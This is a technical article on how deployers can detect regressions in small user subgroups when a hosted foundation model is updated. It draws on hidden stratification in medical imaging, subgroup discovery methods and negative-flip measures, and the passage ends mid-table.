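# Detecting Regressions in Small Subgroups When a Foundation Model Is Updated

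## How a hosted model changes, and why an average can hide the harm

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that other organisations use for many purposes, from translation to answering customers' questions. Most of these organisations don't have a copy of the model. They send text over the internet to the company that runs it and get text back. The provider is the company that trains or serves the model and decides when it changes, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A deployer is an organisation that builds a service on a provider's model and is responsible for the result.

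Suppose the deployer is an advice charity. It uses a hosted model to answer messages about housing, debt and benefits, and 2% of those messages are in Somali. Its software sends every request to an endpoint, meaning an address and a model name. The charity may not need to change that software for months. During that time the provider can replace the model served under that name, and the software will usually keep working because the format of requests and answers stays the same.

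How much a hosted model can change depends partly on the name used to request it. A snapshot is a model version with its own fixed identifier, meant not to change. An alias is a general name that the provider points to newer versions over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four snapshots released under the alias `chat-latest` between 5 May and 6 August 2026. Pinning means requesting a named snapshot instead of an alias. OpenAI gave the reason for pinning in a 2023 blog post, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. OpenAI wrote that most measures had improved in the new version, but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

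A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which looks just as general, is a snapshot. Pinning a snapshot works only until the provider retires it. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, every request to that snapshot on its own service began to return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

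### What can change behind a fixed name

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and turn an input into an output. A new snapshot normally has new weights. Anthropic commits to not updating the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, but says that changes to the surrounding software occasionally produce "minor differences in observable behavior". If a deployer sees an unexpected difference under a previously stable ID, Anthropic says the most likely cause is a change to that software.

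*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what providers disclose about changes after release, points out that governance rules focus mainly on the weights, while many changes happen elsewhere. One part of the surrounding software that can change is the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. The charity writes its own system prompt, and a provider may use another that outsiders cannot inspect.

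Safety filters check requests or answers and block some of them. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two services. Filters also change between versions. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Claude Opus 5.5 runs a biology filter in addition to the cybersecurity one, and a request that a filter declines returns a success code, with a separate field marking the refusal. Software that checks only for error codes would count the refusal as an answer.

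Routing decides which machine or which version of a model handles a request. None of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample reports the route in its responses. Numerical precision is the number of bits the server uses for each number in its calculations. Using fewer bits makes a model cheaper to run but its arithmetic less exact. Together AI, which hosts other firms' models, discloses that it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format. Its competitor Groq serves the same weights but does not disclose the precision.

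Default settings apply whenever a request omits a value. In April 2026, OpenAI made "medium" the default reasoning effort for GPT-5.5. This setting controls how much intermediate reasoning a model produces before it answers. A deployer that had never set it would get the new default on moving to GPT-5.5.

Providers announce some of these changes. On 13 March 2026, OpenAI reported that it had fixed the image-processing component of GPT-5.4 without changing the model's name, and told customers they did not need to do anything. A silent update is a change to the served system that the provider does not disclose for a named version and date. This fix was not silent, because the notice gave both. A volunteer who types a Somali question into the provider's public chat application is not testing the charity's service, because the application may run a different version, system prompt or filter from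 the endpoint the charity uses.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The serving software then picks a token at random, weighted by those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes, and adds it to the text. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore diverge at any token, after which each run continues from different text.

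Temperature controls how evenly probability is spread across the possible next tokens. If token i has score z_i, its probability at temperature T is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and at temperature 2 they become 55% and 45%. At temperature 0 the software always picks the more likely token, which should make every run identical.

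A model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0. The AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open Qwen model at that setting and received 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

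The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds, so the charity's answer can depend on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers matched. The change made the server slower. In a separate timing test, a standard server took 26 seconds and the improved version of the repeatable one took 42.

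*Stochastic CHAOS* calls the two sources intentional randomness and implementation randomness.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes run-to-run variation that is a design choice from variation that is a side effect of the serving system. A deployer can turn down only the intentional kind. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the side effect negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model is less certain of its wording in Somali than in English, its Somali answers would therefore vary more from run to run. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that small differences compound over tokens and turns, so long exchanges add to the variation.

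Deployers are losing control even over the intentional randomness in a model's outputs. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets a temperature other than the default. GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature at all. Some providers offer a seed, a number that makes the random draws repeatable, but Cohere's *predictable outputs* warns that updates to the model may invalidate it.

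One changed answer therefore doesn't show that the model has changed. If an unchanged model answers a question correctly nine times in ten, two independent runs will give one right and one wrong answer with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Someone who asked the question before and after a supposed update would see a difference in correctness that often even if there had been no update. One unchanged answer is equally weak evidence that the model has stayed the same.

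In published tests, too, it can be hard to tell a silent change from chance. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, had Claude models write short programs. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change in the provider's infrastructure. But they also found that the same prompt could pass all checks in one run and fail in another, so chance explains the failure about as well.

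An overall score can stay steady while the results for individual cases change. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes three identical runs in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements. The success rate stayed close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for only 33 of the requirements.

### Change, regression and lost capability

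A behavioural regression is a change between versions that makes the output worse by the deployer's own standard. Many changes are not regressions, such as a different greeting or the same correct advice in fewer words. But if shorter answers leave out the deadline for an appeal, the charity has a regression, even if most other customers prefer the shorter style.

A model can also regress without losing an ability. Suppose the new version starts answering Somali messages in English. The people who wrote them are worse off, but the charity may be able to fix this by adding a line to its system prompt. If the new version answers in Somali but gets the housing rules wrong whatever the instructions, the problem is more serious, and the charity may need a different model. The charity can tell these cases apart by trying a few different prompts and settings.

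An update can change a model's default settings without reducing its ability. When a request omits the effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 runs at "medium", whereas its predecessor ran at "high". A deployer can restore "high" by setting it explicitly. Anthropic says the newer model tends to reason more at any given setting, so the lower default does not by itself mean worse answers. A deployer has to run its own cases to find out whether its answers got worse.

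### The arithmetic of a hidden loss

Now let the charity's provider release an update. Accuracy on Somali messages falls from 90% to 60%, and accuracy on all the others rises by one point. For 10,000 messages, with a starting accuracy of 90% throughout, the counts are these:

| Messages | Number | Right before | Right after | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Somali | 200 | 180 | 120 | −60 |
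| All others | 9,800 | 8,820 | 8,918 | +98 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,038 | +38 |

The average rises by 0.38 points because the larger group adds 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 and the Somali messages subtract 0.02 × 30 = 0.60. The charity does give 38 more correct answers overall than before. But if no Somali answer has improved, a third of the Somali messages it used to answer correctly now get wrong answers.

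The average weights each group by its size, so for a subgroup of 2%, a one-point gain elsewhere offsets a loss of 0.98 / 0.02 = 49 points in the subgroup. With that gain, Somali accuracy could drop from 90% to 41% before the average stopped rising. Without any gain elsewhere, the 30-point fall would lower the average by 0.6 points, which could easily go unnoticed in a small test because of ordinary variation between runs.

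A separate score for Somali shows the loss if someone has labeled which messages are in Somali. Language is fairly easy to label. Other subgroups, such as people who mix languages or describe two problems in one message, may have no label. Poor performance on a subgroup that isn't labeled in the test data is called hidden stratification.

### Three tasks for a deployer

To notice a change, the charity first needs answers from before and after the update, and enough of both to rule out chance. A small organisation may have kept neither the old answers nor a fixed list of questions. Complaints are an unreliable signal. In the example, the total number of wrong answers falls from 1,000 to 962, so complaints might well fall too, and someone who receives fluent but mistaken advice may not know that it is wrong. Chishti and colleagues observe that a deployer who does find a difference can seldom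 tell whether it comes from new weights, a new safety policy, the serving system or randomness.

The charity must also find out whom the change affects. A random sample of 200 messages would contain about four in Somali, too few to distinguish a fall of 30 points from chance. The charity can collect more Somali messages, but only once it has thought to check that group. It could also divide its users by topic, age, dialect or message length, and each further group needs its own cases and someone able to mark the answers.

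Judging whether the change matters takes knowledge that no provider has. A score may count a clumsy Somali greeting and a wrong date for an eviction hearing as one error each. To tell them apart, the charity needs someone who reads Somali and knows housing law. It also needs to decide beforehand how many errors of each kind it will tolerate. Chishti and colleagues set such limits by intuition in their trial and list how to set them properly as an open problem.

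Purchased tools reduce some of this work, but vendors can withdraw them too. OpenAI offered deployers a hosted platform for running their own tests, then announced in June 2026 that it would shut the platform down on 30 November, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. At a charity that had built its checks there, the same few people who look after everything else would have had to move them within six months.

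## Unlabelled subgroups in medical images

The term hidden stratification comes from research on medical images. A dataset may label an X-ray "lung cancer" without recording whether the tumour is solid or where in the lung it lies. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) measured how image classifiers performed on subgroups that their training labels left out. The classifiers were not language models and were not updated during the study, but each image had a definite diagnosis, so the researchers could measure how much performance on a subgroup differed from the average. This is much harder to measure with an advice charity's free-text answers.

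### The collapsed lung and the chest drain

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space around the lung and pressing on it. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, but a patient who already has a drain is at almost no risk from it.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a copy of CheXNet, a chest X-ray classifier from 2017. The copy was trained on data from CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist who looked through the classifier's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, who is a radiologist, then recorded whether each test image showed a drain, and found that 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had one.

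To compare the two groups, the researchers used AUC, short for "area under the curve". Suppose someone picks at random one X-ray with a pneumothorax and one without. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives the first a higher score. Say it scores two images with the condition at 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 2 × 3 = 6 possible pairs, and the image with the condition scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. For P positive and N negative cases:

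AUC = (pairs in which the positive case scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / (P × N)

The curve in the name plots the share of sick patients the classifier finds against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability above. Because AUC covers all thresholds at once, it doesn't measure how many patients the classifier would miss at the threshold a hospital uses. The table therefore also gives the share of cases found at the threshold where the classifier wrongly flags half of the images without a pneumothorax.

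| Test images | AUC | Cases found at that threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

At that threshold the classifier missed 1% of the cases with a drain and 15% of those without one. The paper's abstract reports relative differences of over 20% on clinically important subsets, but its main text gives "up to 20%". The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is 22% of the lower figure and 18% of the higher one.

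A hospital would want such a classifier mainly for untreated patients, and it scored far lower on them than it did overall. The drain may not explain the whole gap, because small untreated pneumothoraces are faint and, according to the paper, radiologists often miss them too.

Others have since found the same pattern. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet did poorly on a separate set of pneumothoraces without drains, and notably better as the share with drains rose. Some developers now remove this clue. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded all images with drains and still reported AUCs above 0.94.

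A newer classifier can also avoid the problem without this step. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial product on 2,557 chest X-ray studies. Its AUC for an ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981. They had decided that a difference of more than 0.05 would matter to patients, and found the product no worse in any of their subgroups, including studies with a drain present. But they chose those subgroups in advance, so the result can't rule out a weakness in one they didn't think of.

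### Four conditions that weaken a subgroup

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues name four conditions under which a model tends to do badly on a subgroup. One is low prevalence, when the subgroup is rare in the training data. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses, by training a model to predict only the broad classes. In some classes, accuracy on the worst subclass was over 30 points below accuracy on the whole class. When they shuffled the subclass labels at random, the variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so chance explains only a minor part of the spread. They then removed 75% of the dolphins from the training data. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%.

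Poor labels have a similar effect. When the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training images of mountains, accuracy dropped by 17 points on mountains and by five points on the broad class. Medical labels can be uneven in this way because radiologists may not record findings that don't affect treatment. In MURA, a collection of limb X-rays, 92% of the images with fractures were labelled "abnormal", but only 60% of those with worn joints were. The AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for worn joints. The researchers doubt that this particular gap would harm anyone, since worn joints are rarely urgent.

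Subtle features also make a subgroup harder to classify. A classifier of hip X-rays had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98% of all fractures, but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. A classifier can still do well on a small subgroup if its features are obvious. Metal implants in MURA were rarer than fractures and had less reliable labels, yet the AUC for them was 0.98, because metal stands out on an X-ray.

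The last condition is a spurious correlate, a feature that tends to accompany the right answer without being the reason for it, like the chest drain. A model that relies on such a feature does worse on cases without it. The charity can't inspect its provider's training data to learn which of these conditions apply to Somali, so it has to test the answers.

### Three ways of looking

The most direct approach is to list the subgroups in advance and label the test data accordingly, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion. It gives a separate score for each subgroup, and a profession can agree on the list. However, experts have to spend time labelling every test case for every subgroup, and the method misses any subgroup that nobody thought to list. A list can also go out of date, for example when a new treatment changes what X-rays look like.

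In error auditing, a person reads through the model's mistakes and looks for something they have in common. This takes less labour than labelling everything, and it is how the researchers discovered the problem with drains. But it depends on what the auditor notices, and a rare subgroup produces few errors to notice. In the charity's example, 80 of the 962 wrong answers after the update were in Somali, so someone who read 50 wrong answers at random would see about four in Somali.

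Clustering automates part of the search. A classifier turns each image into a long list of numbers, its features, before it produces a score. The k-means algorithm divides the images into k groups with similar features. The researchers tried two to five groups, ignored those with 100 images or fewer, and compared groups with high and low error rates. This worked well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the images in the high-error group had a drain, against 84% in the low-error group. It failed on MURA, where worn joints made up 12% of the high-error group and 8% of the low-error group, so the clusters barely helped to identify the weakest subgroup.

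With clustering, the expert doesn't have to guess the subgroup, but someone still has to work out what the images in a cluster share. Clustering misses any subgroup whose features don't set it apart. It also needs features, which a text endpoint does not normally return. The charity could get them from a separate embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers.

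### Automatic subgroup discovery

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) developed clustering into a full method called GEORGE. It first trains an ordinary classifier on the broad labels, then compresses each image's features and clusters the images within each class. Standard clustering tended to overlook small groups, so GEORGE splits the data more finely than usual and discards splits that look spurious. Finally, it trains a second classifier to do as well as possible on the worst cluster instead of on average.

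The paper argues that clustering should be able to find weak subgroups because a classifier's prediction depends only on the features. If two subgroups of the same class had identical feature distributions, the classifier would do equally well on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the features differ, and the larger the gap, the easier the subgroups are to separate. This argument applies to the classifier's own features, and the features from a separate embedding model may not differ.

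One test of GEORGE used CelebA, a collection of face photographs, and the task was to recognise blond hair. Only 6% of the blond people in CelebA are men. An ordinary classifier was right 95.7% of the time overall but 41.1% of the time on its worst subgroup, the blond men. GEORGE raised the worst-subgroup figure to 52.4%, while training with the true subgroup labels raised it to 85.9%. GEORGE was more useful for measuring the problem than for fixing it. The ordinary classifier's accuracy on the worst of GEORGE's clusters was 59.1%, which revealed a serious problem but understated it. The cluster that best matched the blond men contained about 90% of them, but they made up only 13% of it, so someone looking through it could easily have missed what was wrong.

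GEORGE also found a subgroup that the researchers had not labelled, though in only 60% of runs. In a set of skin images, 48% of the harmless lesions had a brightly coloured patch beside them, which made them easy to classify. In the successful runs, GEORGE split the harmless lesions without a patch into two clusters. In one cluster, 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, and in the other fewer than 7% had. The AUC was 0.956 overall but 0.872 on the biopsy cases.

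A deployer can't retrain a hosted model, so only the measuring half of GEORGE is of use to it. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, presented in 2025 at MICCAI, a conference on medical imaging, concentrated on that half. They adapted an existing discovery algorithm named Domino to monitor a classifier's performance. CLIP, a general-purpose image model, turns each image i into features z_i, and the classifier under test supplies its prediction ŷ_i. The algorithm then looks for groups j that make this sum over all images as large as possible:

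Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) × P(z_i | j) × P(ŷ_i | j)^γ

P(j) is the share of images in group j, and the other two terms measure how typical the image's features and prediction are of that group. The number γ sets how much the prediction counts. The researchers fitted 15 groups on one set of images and measured accuracy on another. The original Domino also uses the correct diagnoses to form groups, but the researchers removed that part. A hospital could therefore group new images before anyone has diagnosed them, though it would still need diagnoses to calculate each group's accuracy.

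To test the method on known subgroups, the researchers added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag. Each mark appeared more often on images with the disease, so the classifier learned to rely on it. Someone who knew only about the lines would have missed most of the resulting gap in accuracy. Without information about either mark, the algorithm found groups whose accuracy matched that of the true subgroups.

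They then applied it to real data without added marks. On 22,281 chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, accuracy was around 90% in most of the discovered groups but below 60% in some. When they split the same patients by recorded attributes such as age, sex and ethnicity, no group had accuracy that low. On 68,496 skin images, they found a group of 721 harmless and 17 malignant lesions that the classifier labelled correctly only 5% of the time.

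These results probably make discovery look somewhat better than it is. The main measure is the difference between the best and worst groups, which tends to grow with the number of groups, and discovery produced 15 groups while splitting by sex produces two. A control with shuffled groups, like the one on CIFAR-100, would show how much this matters. The 5% figure may also result from the algorithm's use of predictions to form groups. At least 680 of the roughly 700 errors in that group must be harmless lesions that the classifier called malignant, and the algorithm may have grouped many of these false alarms together whether or not the lesions had anything else in common.

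The groups also varied in how easy they were to interpret. On the skin images, they corresponded well to the colour and size of the lesion. On the chest X-rays, they didn't match age, sex or ethnicity, so a hospital could learn that its classifier fails some patients without learning which ones.

### Whether people can use what the algorithms find

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can draw correct conclusions from discovered groups. They ran Domino and another algorithm, PlaneSpot, on a model that recognises objects in everyday photographs. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs and described in words where the model did badly. For comparison, some of the groups were random samples of the model's mistakes. The researchers then collected new photographs that fitted each description, and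 counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than on photographs of the object in general.

By that standard, 73% of the descriptions were correct with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with the random sample of mistakes. Only Domino was significantly better than the random sample. So discovery algorithms can help, but even with Domino more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong.

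The students had no good way to tell which conclusions to trust, because a description that fitted most of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. The researchers think this is because the algorithms look for errors, so they may select the photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out the many it got right. The group then looks coherent even if the model has no general problem with broccoli on pizza. The students also often disagreed about what a group showed, and all three who saw it agreed in only 25% of cases.

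Later work mostly accepts this criticism and gives discovery a smaller role. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats discovered groups as a source of hypotheses and offers a tool for the next step, finding all the examples that fit a description, including those the model gets right. *CB-SLICE* (2026) tries to make the groups more meaningful by building them from named concepts that the model uses in its predictions. This works only if people have labelled the data with a complete and accurate set of concepts, which brings back much of the work of listing subgroups in advance.

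It is also hard to find out what the algorithms miss. *HiBug2* (2025) points out that there is no true list of error groups to compare the results with and no standard way to evaluate the methods. The groups also aren't separate faults, since in one of the paper's experiments, fixing one group improved others that overlapped with it.

### From one model to two versions

Most discovery methods look for places where a single model is weak. For an update, that is the wrong target. If both versions get 60% of a subgroup right, the subgroup has a problem but not a regression. If accuracy falls from 98% to 90%, there is a regression, even though a search of the new version alone might rank that subgroup among its strengths. To look for regressions, the charity would have to cluster the cases on which the versions differ:

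1. Run both versions on the same messages, and run the old version twice to see how many answers differ without any update.
2. Keep the messages on which the old and new versions differ. If someone can mark the answers, keep those that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong (negative flips).
3. Group these messages by similarity and describe each group in words, such as "Somali messages about eviction".
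4. Collect fresh messages that fit the description, whether or not anything seems wrong with the answers, and run both versions on them.

The charity should compare each group's share of the changed answers in step 3 with its share of all messages. A large group is not in itself a warning sign, since housing may dominate the changed answers only because most messages are about housing.

Step 4 is necessary because a search through many groups will turn up some that look bad by chance. Suppose the update has no effect, but 5% of messages go from a right answer to a wrong one because of ordinary randomness. The charity sorts 1,000 messages into 50 groups of 20. Each group has a 1.6% chance of containing four or more such messages, but the chance that at least one of the 50 groups does is 55%. If the charity then tests the suspicious group on 20 fresh messages, the chance of seeing four or more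 such changes is again 1.6%. *Tempo* (2025), a tool for exploring subgroups, uses the same safeguard by searching one part of the data and displaying results from another.

An update can harm a subgroup even when testing finds no harm. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an update that harmed one of 32 subgroups slightly more than the permitted limit, with 512 test cases in each subgroup. A rule that released the update unless a test detected harm released it in 99.7% of trials, while a rule that required evidence that every subgroup was within the limit released it in 2.6%. The stricter rule needs more data, and how much depends on the size of the loss and of the subgroup.

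*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) searches for differences between two language models. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, on words in context and the probability each model gave them. The autoencoder breaks this information down into features, such as the word "were" in "if you were", and the method keeps the features on which one model predicted the words clearly better than the other. The pairs of models with the closest average scores had the most distinct differences. The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which a deployer may not be able to get from a hosted endpoint.

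Two newer methods need only the models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 real user prompts to two models and had a language model describe how each pair of answers differed. They clustered the descriptions, summarised each cluster in a sentence and checked the sentences on 500 other prompts. They found an undocumented change in style between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with the share of answers containing tables rising from 0.7% to 13.9%.

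Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, group the prompts and then look within each group for differences between two models' answers. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference. Another uses the proposal to predict which model wrote each of a set of fresh answers. Pope and colleagues keep a proposal only if these predictions are more accurate than chance, after correcting for the number of proposals tested. Each proposal costs about $0.09 on average. In one test, they compared a model with a copy that other researchers had altered to forget Harry Potter. They found no differences on prompts about personality and values, but the altered model more often gave vague or wrong answers to prompts that asked for facts about people and things.

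Both methods detect differences, but someone at the charity would still have to decide which differences are regressions. What the methods detect also depends on the prompts. Kempf and colleagues tested their method on a model that some of them had helped train, for an earlier study, to assume that its user is a woman. The method missed this assumption completely because few of the prompts gave the model occasion to show it. So few of the charity's messages are in Somali that it would have to add more before either method could find a pattern in them.

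## Answers that get worse when a model improves

When a new version of a model replaces an old one, every test case has one of four outcomes. Both versions get it right, both get it wrong, the new version corrects an old mistake (a positive flip), or the new version gets wrong what the old one got right (a negative flip). Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 82% on 100 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
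|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old version right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The 75 cases that both versions get right count equally towards both accuracies, so they cancel out:

change in accuracy = positive flips − negative flips = 7% − 5% = 2 points

Positive and negative flips are both shares of all cases. The same two-point gain could come from 2% positive flips and no negative ones, or from 20% positive and 18% negative. Negative flips can't exceed 18% because they are all errors of the new version, which is wrong on 18% of cases. With 5% negative flips, the update makes 5 of every 80 previously correct answers wrong, or 6.25%.

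Research papers use both figures, 5% and 6.25%, and often call both the negative flip rate. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, divides the number of negative flips by the number of all cases, which gives 5% here. A deployer usually needs the 6.25% figure, the share of previously correct answers that become wrong. Multiplying it by the old accuracy gives the share of all cases (6.25% × 0.80 = 5%). The choice matters most when comparing groups. If the old version got 90% of English messages right but only 40% of Somali ones, and 4% of all cases in each language are negative flips, English loses 4.4% of its correct answers and Somali loses 10%.

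### New errors from noisy training data

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if everything that worked with the old version still works. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to machine learning with two scores. The first is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which is 75/80 or about 94% in the table above. The second is the share of the new version's mistakes that the old version also made, which is 13/18 or about 72%. The second score matters because people who work with a model learn to watch for its usual mistakes, and a new one can catch them unprepared.

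Flips occur even when the training data stays the same. The researchers trained a simple credit-risk model twice on the same data, with different random starting points. Accuracy averaged 70.5%, but the second model misclassified 5.5% of the cases that the first had got right.

They then gave the second model more training data, with errors added to one part of it. In a test with film reviews, they reversed the labels of some training reviews that contained the word "comedy". When they reversed 40% to 47% of the labels on such reviews, accuracy rose on both positive and negative reviews but fell on comedies, so someone who checked only the positive and negative scores would have approved the update. With 47% of the labels reversed, comedies made up 59.5% of the negative flips, compared with 20% when the labels were correct.

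Another test used a model that reads printed characters. The larger training set had wrong labels for a quarter of certain look-alike characters, such as the digit 0 and the letter o. Overall accuracy still rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. Accuracy on capital Z fell from 79% to 21%, although its labels were correct. Errors on single letters accumulate in any system that needs whole words. If errors on different letters are independent, the chance of misreading a word is one minus the product of the accuracies on its letters. For "ZUP", an invented name on a list of fraudulent companies, that chance rose from 49% to 85%.

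If a provider added a lot of badly machine-translated Somali to its training data, the charity could face the same problem, and the only sign it would see is negative flips concentrated in Somali.

In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) measured flips on language tasks after replacing BERT-base, a language model from 2018, with the larger BERT-large. Accuracy at recognising duplicate questions rose from 90.76% to 91.11%, but 2.82% of all cases were negative flips, eight times the gain. However, retraining BERT-base with a new random seed produced 2.32% negative flips on the same task, so most of the flips may come from retraining itself rather than from the larger model.

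The flips also clustered by linguistic skill. The researchers generated 500 test cases for each of ten skills, such as recognising that two sentences differ only by a synonym. BERT-base passed every synonym case, while BERT-large failed 77% of them on average over five training runs. Each trained model tended to pass or fail nearly all the cases for a skill. The test sentences came from templates, so they are more uniform than real questions, but they show how a small overall flip rate can include the loss of nearly a whole skill.

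### Training a new version to keep old answers

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, studied updates to open language models that organisations adapt to their own tasks. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that an organisation trains while leaving the base model unchanged. When the base model changes, the organisation has to train the adapter again. The researchers did this with the same data and procedure for the old and new base models, then counted flips. They also developed a method, MUSCLE, to reduce them. These are the results on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending to a short text:

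| Update | Accuracy | Negative flips, all cases | Share of old correct answers lost | Negative flips with MUSCLE, all cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 1 to 2 | 72.7% → 72.9% | 10.3% | 14.1% | 6.1% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 72.2% → 71.5% | 10.5% | 14.5% | 6.4% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | 69.8% → 78.0% | 3.1% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | 32.4% → 69.8% | 2.5% | 7.6% | 2.3% |

The Llama update left accuracy almost unchanged but turned one in seven correct answers wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues conclude that flips are most common when the two versions have similar accuracy, though the choice of denominator affects this comparison. The update from Phi 1 to 1.5 has the fewest flips as a share of all cases, but it lost a larger share of correct answers than the update from Phi 1.5 to 2, because Phi 1 had so few correct answers.

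MUSCLE starts with the adapter for the new version and trains it further on the same task. At each token of the training text, it pulls the probabilities of the model being trained towards the new version's if that model predicts the correct token, and towards the old version's if it doesn't.

For the Llama update, this method cut negative flips by 41% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Better accuracy reduces flips on its own, but total errors fell by only 24%, so the general improvement doesn't explain the whole drop in flips. For the Phi updates, the method made almost no difference on HellaSwag. On school maths problems, it cut flips by 29% for the update from Phi 1.5 to 2 and by 2% to 11% for the other three.

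Flips are harder to define in free text. Echterhoff and colleagues scored summaries of conversations by how many words they shared with a reference summary, and counted any drop in the score as a negative flip. By that measure, 49% of summaries got worse from Llama 1 to Llama 2, although the average score rose slightly. Many of these drops may be trivial, so a charity that compares free-text advice has to decide how much worse an answer must be to count as a flip.

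A provider can also cause negative flips by training a model on people's preferences between answers. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that stopped answering the question "What are the toughest questions in the world?" after this training. The paper's method pulls the model back towards its earlier version only on examples where it has got worse. In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo judged the new answer worse than the old one in 39.9% of cases without the method and 31.9% with it. Both this method and MUSCLE change a model's weights, so a deployer using a closed endpoint would need the provider to apply them.

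### Comparing each group with its own past

Reducing flips on average can still leave one group with most of them. Bertran, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility*, proposed a training method that compares each group's results with what that group had before. It uses the loss, a number that grows as a model's predictions get further from the right answers. If L_g(new) and L_g(old) are the average losses of the two versions on group g, the method looks for the new model that makes this as small as possible:

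the largest value, over all groups g, of L_g(new) − L_g(old)

In practice, every group also keeps a small minimum weight. An older approach minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, without looking at the old version. The two can disagree. Suppose a provider has to choose between two candidates for the charity's new model:

| | Loss on Somali | Loss on other messages |
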